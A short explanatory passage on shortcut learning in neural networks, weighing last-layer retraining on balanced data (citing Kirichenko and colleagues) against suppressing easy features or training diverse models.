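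The chess example supports making sure that the network also learns other features, which is milder than suppressing the easy ones. A network that has learned both the arrows and the game can still use the arrows if they turn out to be reliable. Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training often teaches a network both kinds of feature, provided the shortcut sometimes fails in the training data. In that case, training a new last layer on a small balanced set of examples is probably a better first attempt than suppression. If the shortcut never fails, ordinary training may not teach the network the alternative well enough. There is then more reason to train diverse models or remove the easy feature from the data, though someone still has to decide which of the resulting models to trust.
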